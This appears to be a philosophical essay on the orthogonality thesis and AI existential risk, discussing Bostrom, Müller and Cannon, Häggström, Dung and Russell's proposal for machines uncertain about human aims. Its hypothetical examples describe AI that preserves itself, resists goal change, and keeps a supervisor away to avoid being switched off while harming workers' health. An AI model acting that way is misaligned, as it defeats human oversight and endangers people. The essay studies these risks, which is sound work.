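Bostrom calls the conclusion the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point on the graph. In the first step, he stipulates a meaning for "intelligence", which he chose because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do. He leaves open whether their behaviour would be fully rational or morally justified.

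The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection to the second step is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and this would change what it wants. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would defeat this objection. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any such belief, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

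Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures normally, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so very intelligent in the stipulated sense.

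A machine could therefore be superintelligent, far better than people at nearly everything, and have the sole goal of maximising the number of paperclips. Bostrom adds that such a machine would have instrumental reasons to preserve itself, keep its goal and acquire resources, since all of these would help it make more paperclips. It could destroy us without hating us, because we might get in its way and our bodies contain matter it could use.

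### One word in two premises

The orthogonality thesis is one premise of a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

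Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is about what they call general intelligence, which people imagine as something like a human mind with much more ability. The second is about instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that some banks lend money doesn't show that a river bank does.

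Müller and Cannon think that using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't fix the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligent machine should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays superhuman Go but knows nothing outside the game, so it can't decide to seize the electricity supply. To become a threat, it would have to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this wouldn't also question its goal.

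Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with thoughts that an improved Go machine might have. Those who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, but not that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He imagines that something prompts the paperclip machine to consider preserving ecosystems instead. The machine needs a standard to decide which goal is better, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

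The paperclip machine might still change its goal in unusual circumstances. In another of his examples, a more powerful machine threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It can evidently reflect on its goal and revise it, but it does both to get more paperclips.

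Häggström uses the same reasoning to distinguish between the Go machine's thoughts. The machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when other things are equal, so an intelligent machine would avoid believing it. If "bad" means "causing more suffering", the machine can agree and still have no reason to care.

This reply is convincing for a machine with a single, definite final goal, but it assumes that a superintelligent machine would have one. Häggström admits that people often don't know what their final goals are, and he attributes some of our flexibility to this confusion. A machine with similarly vague or conflicting goals might have more to reflect on.

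Häggström also admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. The machine would then give up its paperclip goal and do whatever morality requires. But this might not save us, because if morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace our brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true, but he gives them some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

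In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung thinks even the third claim gives less protection than it seems to. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strongest version, internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without some motivation to avoid it. But there could be people who write excellent ethics papers and don't care at all about behaving well. Internalists usually accept this and say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements.

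A machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. According to Dung, internalism implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. He calls this "not comforting," and it would be no more comforting to refuse to call the machine intelligent.

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but we can restate the argument without it by asking whether a machine could become capable enough to escape human control while keeping a harmful goal. The ability to reflect doesn't rule this out, because what a machine concludes from reflection depends partly on the goals it already has. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

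### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish that dangerous goals are likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim that such goals are possible, then relying on the stronger claim that we should expect them. Bostrom invites some of this criticism. He says the thesis concerns what is logically possible, but he also thinks a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. This claim about ease needs separate evidence, and several recent objections are more relevant to it than to the thesis.

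*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that animal intelligence developed separately from values. But intelligence that serves an organism's own needs can still be dangerous to others, as a wolf's is to sheep. Bostrom had also anticipated the argument. He expected evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, but saw no reason why an artificial mind must.

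Other critics point to how existing models behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) interprets its results as a challenge to the thesis, arguing that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that a much simpler system collected keys and ignored the chests they open, but that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. It adds that models have become much less likely to exploit badly specified instructions.

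A model's ability to explain a mistake is evidence of what it understands, but Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation applies here. A model's tendency not to exploit a bad instruction is better evidence about its goals, because it is evidence of how the model behaves. Neither shows that a capable machine must have good goals, but both could reasonably lower our estimate of how often such machines will have absurd goals.

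Dung points to evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding certain results so that they become more frequent. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points, even though it was a senseless way to play. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward they liked to train a system that copes with a wide range of real tasks. If they couldn't, broad ability would put some limits on a system's goals.

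### Two senses of autonomy

People sometimes say that a machine must be autonomous to be intelligent. "Autonomous" could mean acting without supervision or choosing one's own goals. AlphaZero picks every move without help, but it didn't choose to play chess. A teenager who decides to become a musician has chosen a goal, even if she still needs a teacher to correct her.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They intend the general to show what instrumental intelligence lacks. But her final goal, victory, is still given, and she changes only her instrumental goals. To choose her own final goal, she would have to ask whether to fight the war at all. Both soldiers can act without supervision, and the comparison doesn't show that the general has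 any further kind of autonomy.

Instrumental intelligence doesn't require a machine to choose its final goals. Legg and Hutter's formal measure assumes an agent that selects its own actions, and so acts unsupervised in that limited sense, but the environment supplies the rewards. Planning skill doesn't require even that much independence, because an adviser could devise superb plans and leave somebody else to carry them out. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do economically valuable work, and "autonomous" here also seems to mean working without much supervision.

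The lay concept may require a little autonomy over goals. If intelligence includes good judgement, an intelligent person should notice when a goal isn't worth pursuing, but she need not invent goals of her own. Among the behaviours that laypeople listed in 1985, making up one's own rules came under creativity rather than intelligence. The Chewa adults who emphasised obedience might not even require an intelligent person to notice when a goal isn't worth pursuing.

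*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, though it says the boundary isn't sharp. Separating the terms this way would prevent a good deal of confusion, but many laypeople would have to use "intelligence" more narrowly than they do now.

### Russell's restatement of the goal

Stuart Russell also defines intelligence instrumentally. Müller and Cannon report that he judges something's intelligence by how well we can expect its actions to serve its aims, given the information it has. He thinks AI research is built on a "standard model", which he sums up as "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". He compares the danger of this model to the story of King Midas, whose food turned to gold because he had asked for everything he touched to do so.

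In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that researchers aim to build machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives, rather than machines that achieve objectives of their own. The machine should begin uncertain about what people want and learn about it from their behaviour. Russell keeps the instrumental idea of intelligence but changes whose objectives the machine serves, so his proposal doesn't depend on intelligent machines developing good judgement by themselves.

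An example with invented numbers shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a machine estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it asks first, and people veto the plan whenever it would be bad for them, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The machine therefore has a reason to ask, and a similar reason to let people switch it off. A machine that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking.

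The calculation assumes that people know what is good for them and that asking them has little downside. People's behaviour can also mislead a machine about what they want, since a chess player who blunders doesn't want to lose. Different people also want different things. Even a machine that learned exactly what we want might not be motivated to provide it, so engineers would still have to make serving us its goal.

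### A planner that tries everything

A program that runs a paperclip factory might have ten actions to choose from each hour. To plan six hours ahead, it would list all 1,000,000 (10^6) possible sequences, predict the result of each, and carry out the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. This is brute force in the strict sense. It resembles a small-scale version of AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every possibility.

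Suppose the plan that makes the most paperclips diverts power from the ventilation to an extra machine. If the program's predictions cover only wire and paperclips, it won't take the workers' health into account. If they also cover the workers, it may correctly predict that some will fall ill, but it will still choose that plan unless their illness reduces output, because better predictions don't change its goal.

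Suppose the program also predicts that a supervisor will switch it off if she notices the stuffy air. Plans in which she notices produce fewer paperclips, so the program chooses a plan that keeps her out of the room. It does this without fearing being switched off or ever having thought about its own existence. This also helps to answer Müller and Cannon's question about where a machine's realisations would stop. The program can take the off switch into account because the switch affects the number of paperclips. If replacing its goal were one of its ten actions, it would score that action by the number of paperclips too, and usually reject it.

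A more modest goal might not make such a program safe. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to check that there are 32, and check again, if no other action served its goal better and checking had no downside.

The combinatorial explosion limits how far ahead this planner can plan. Planning a day ahead would mean comparing 10^24 sequences, which would take about 30 million years at a billion a second. A machine that could outwit people in the outside world would need selective search and a good deal of knowledge. But heuristics that helped it find the most productive plan sooner wouldn't, by themselves, give it any concern for the workers.

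Someone using the everyday concept of intelligence may reasonably say that the planner isn't intelligent, because it tries everything and doesn't evaluate whether more paperclips are worth having. But it will still turn off the ventilation unless the engineers include the workers' health in the score, block the action, or build the program to check with people first, as Russell suggests.
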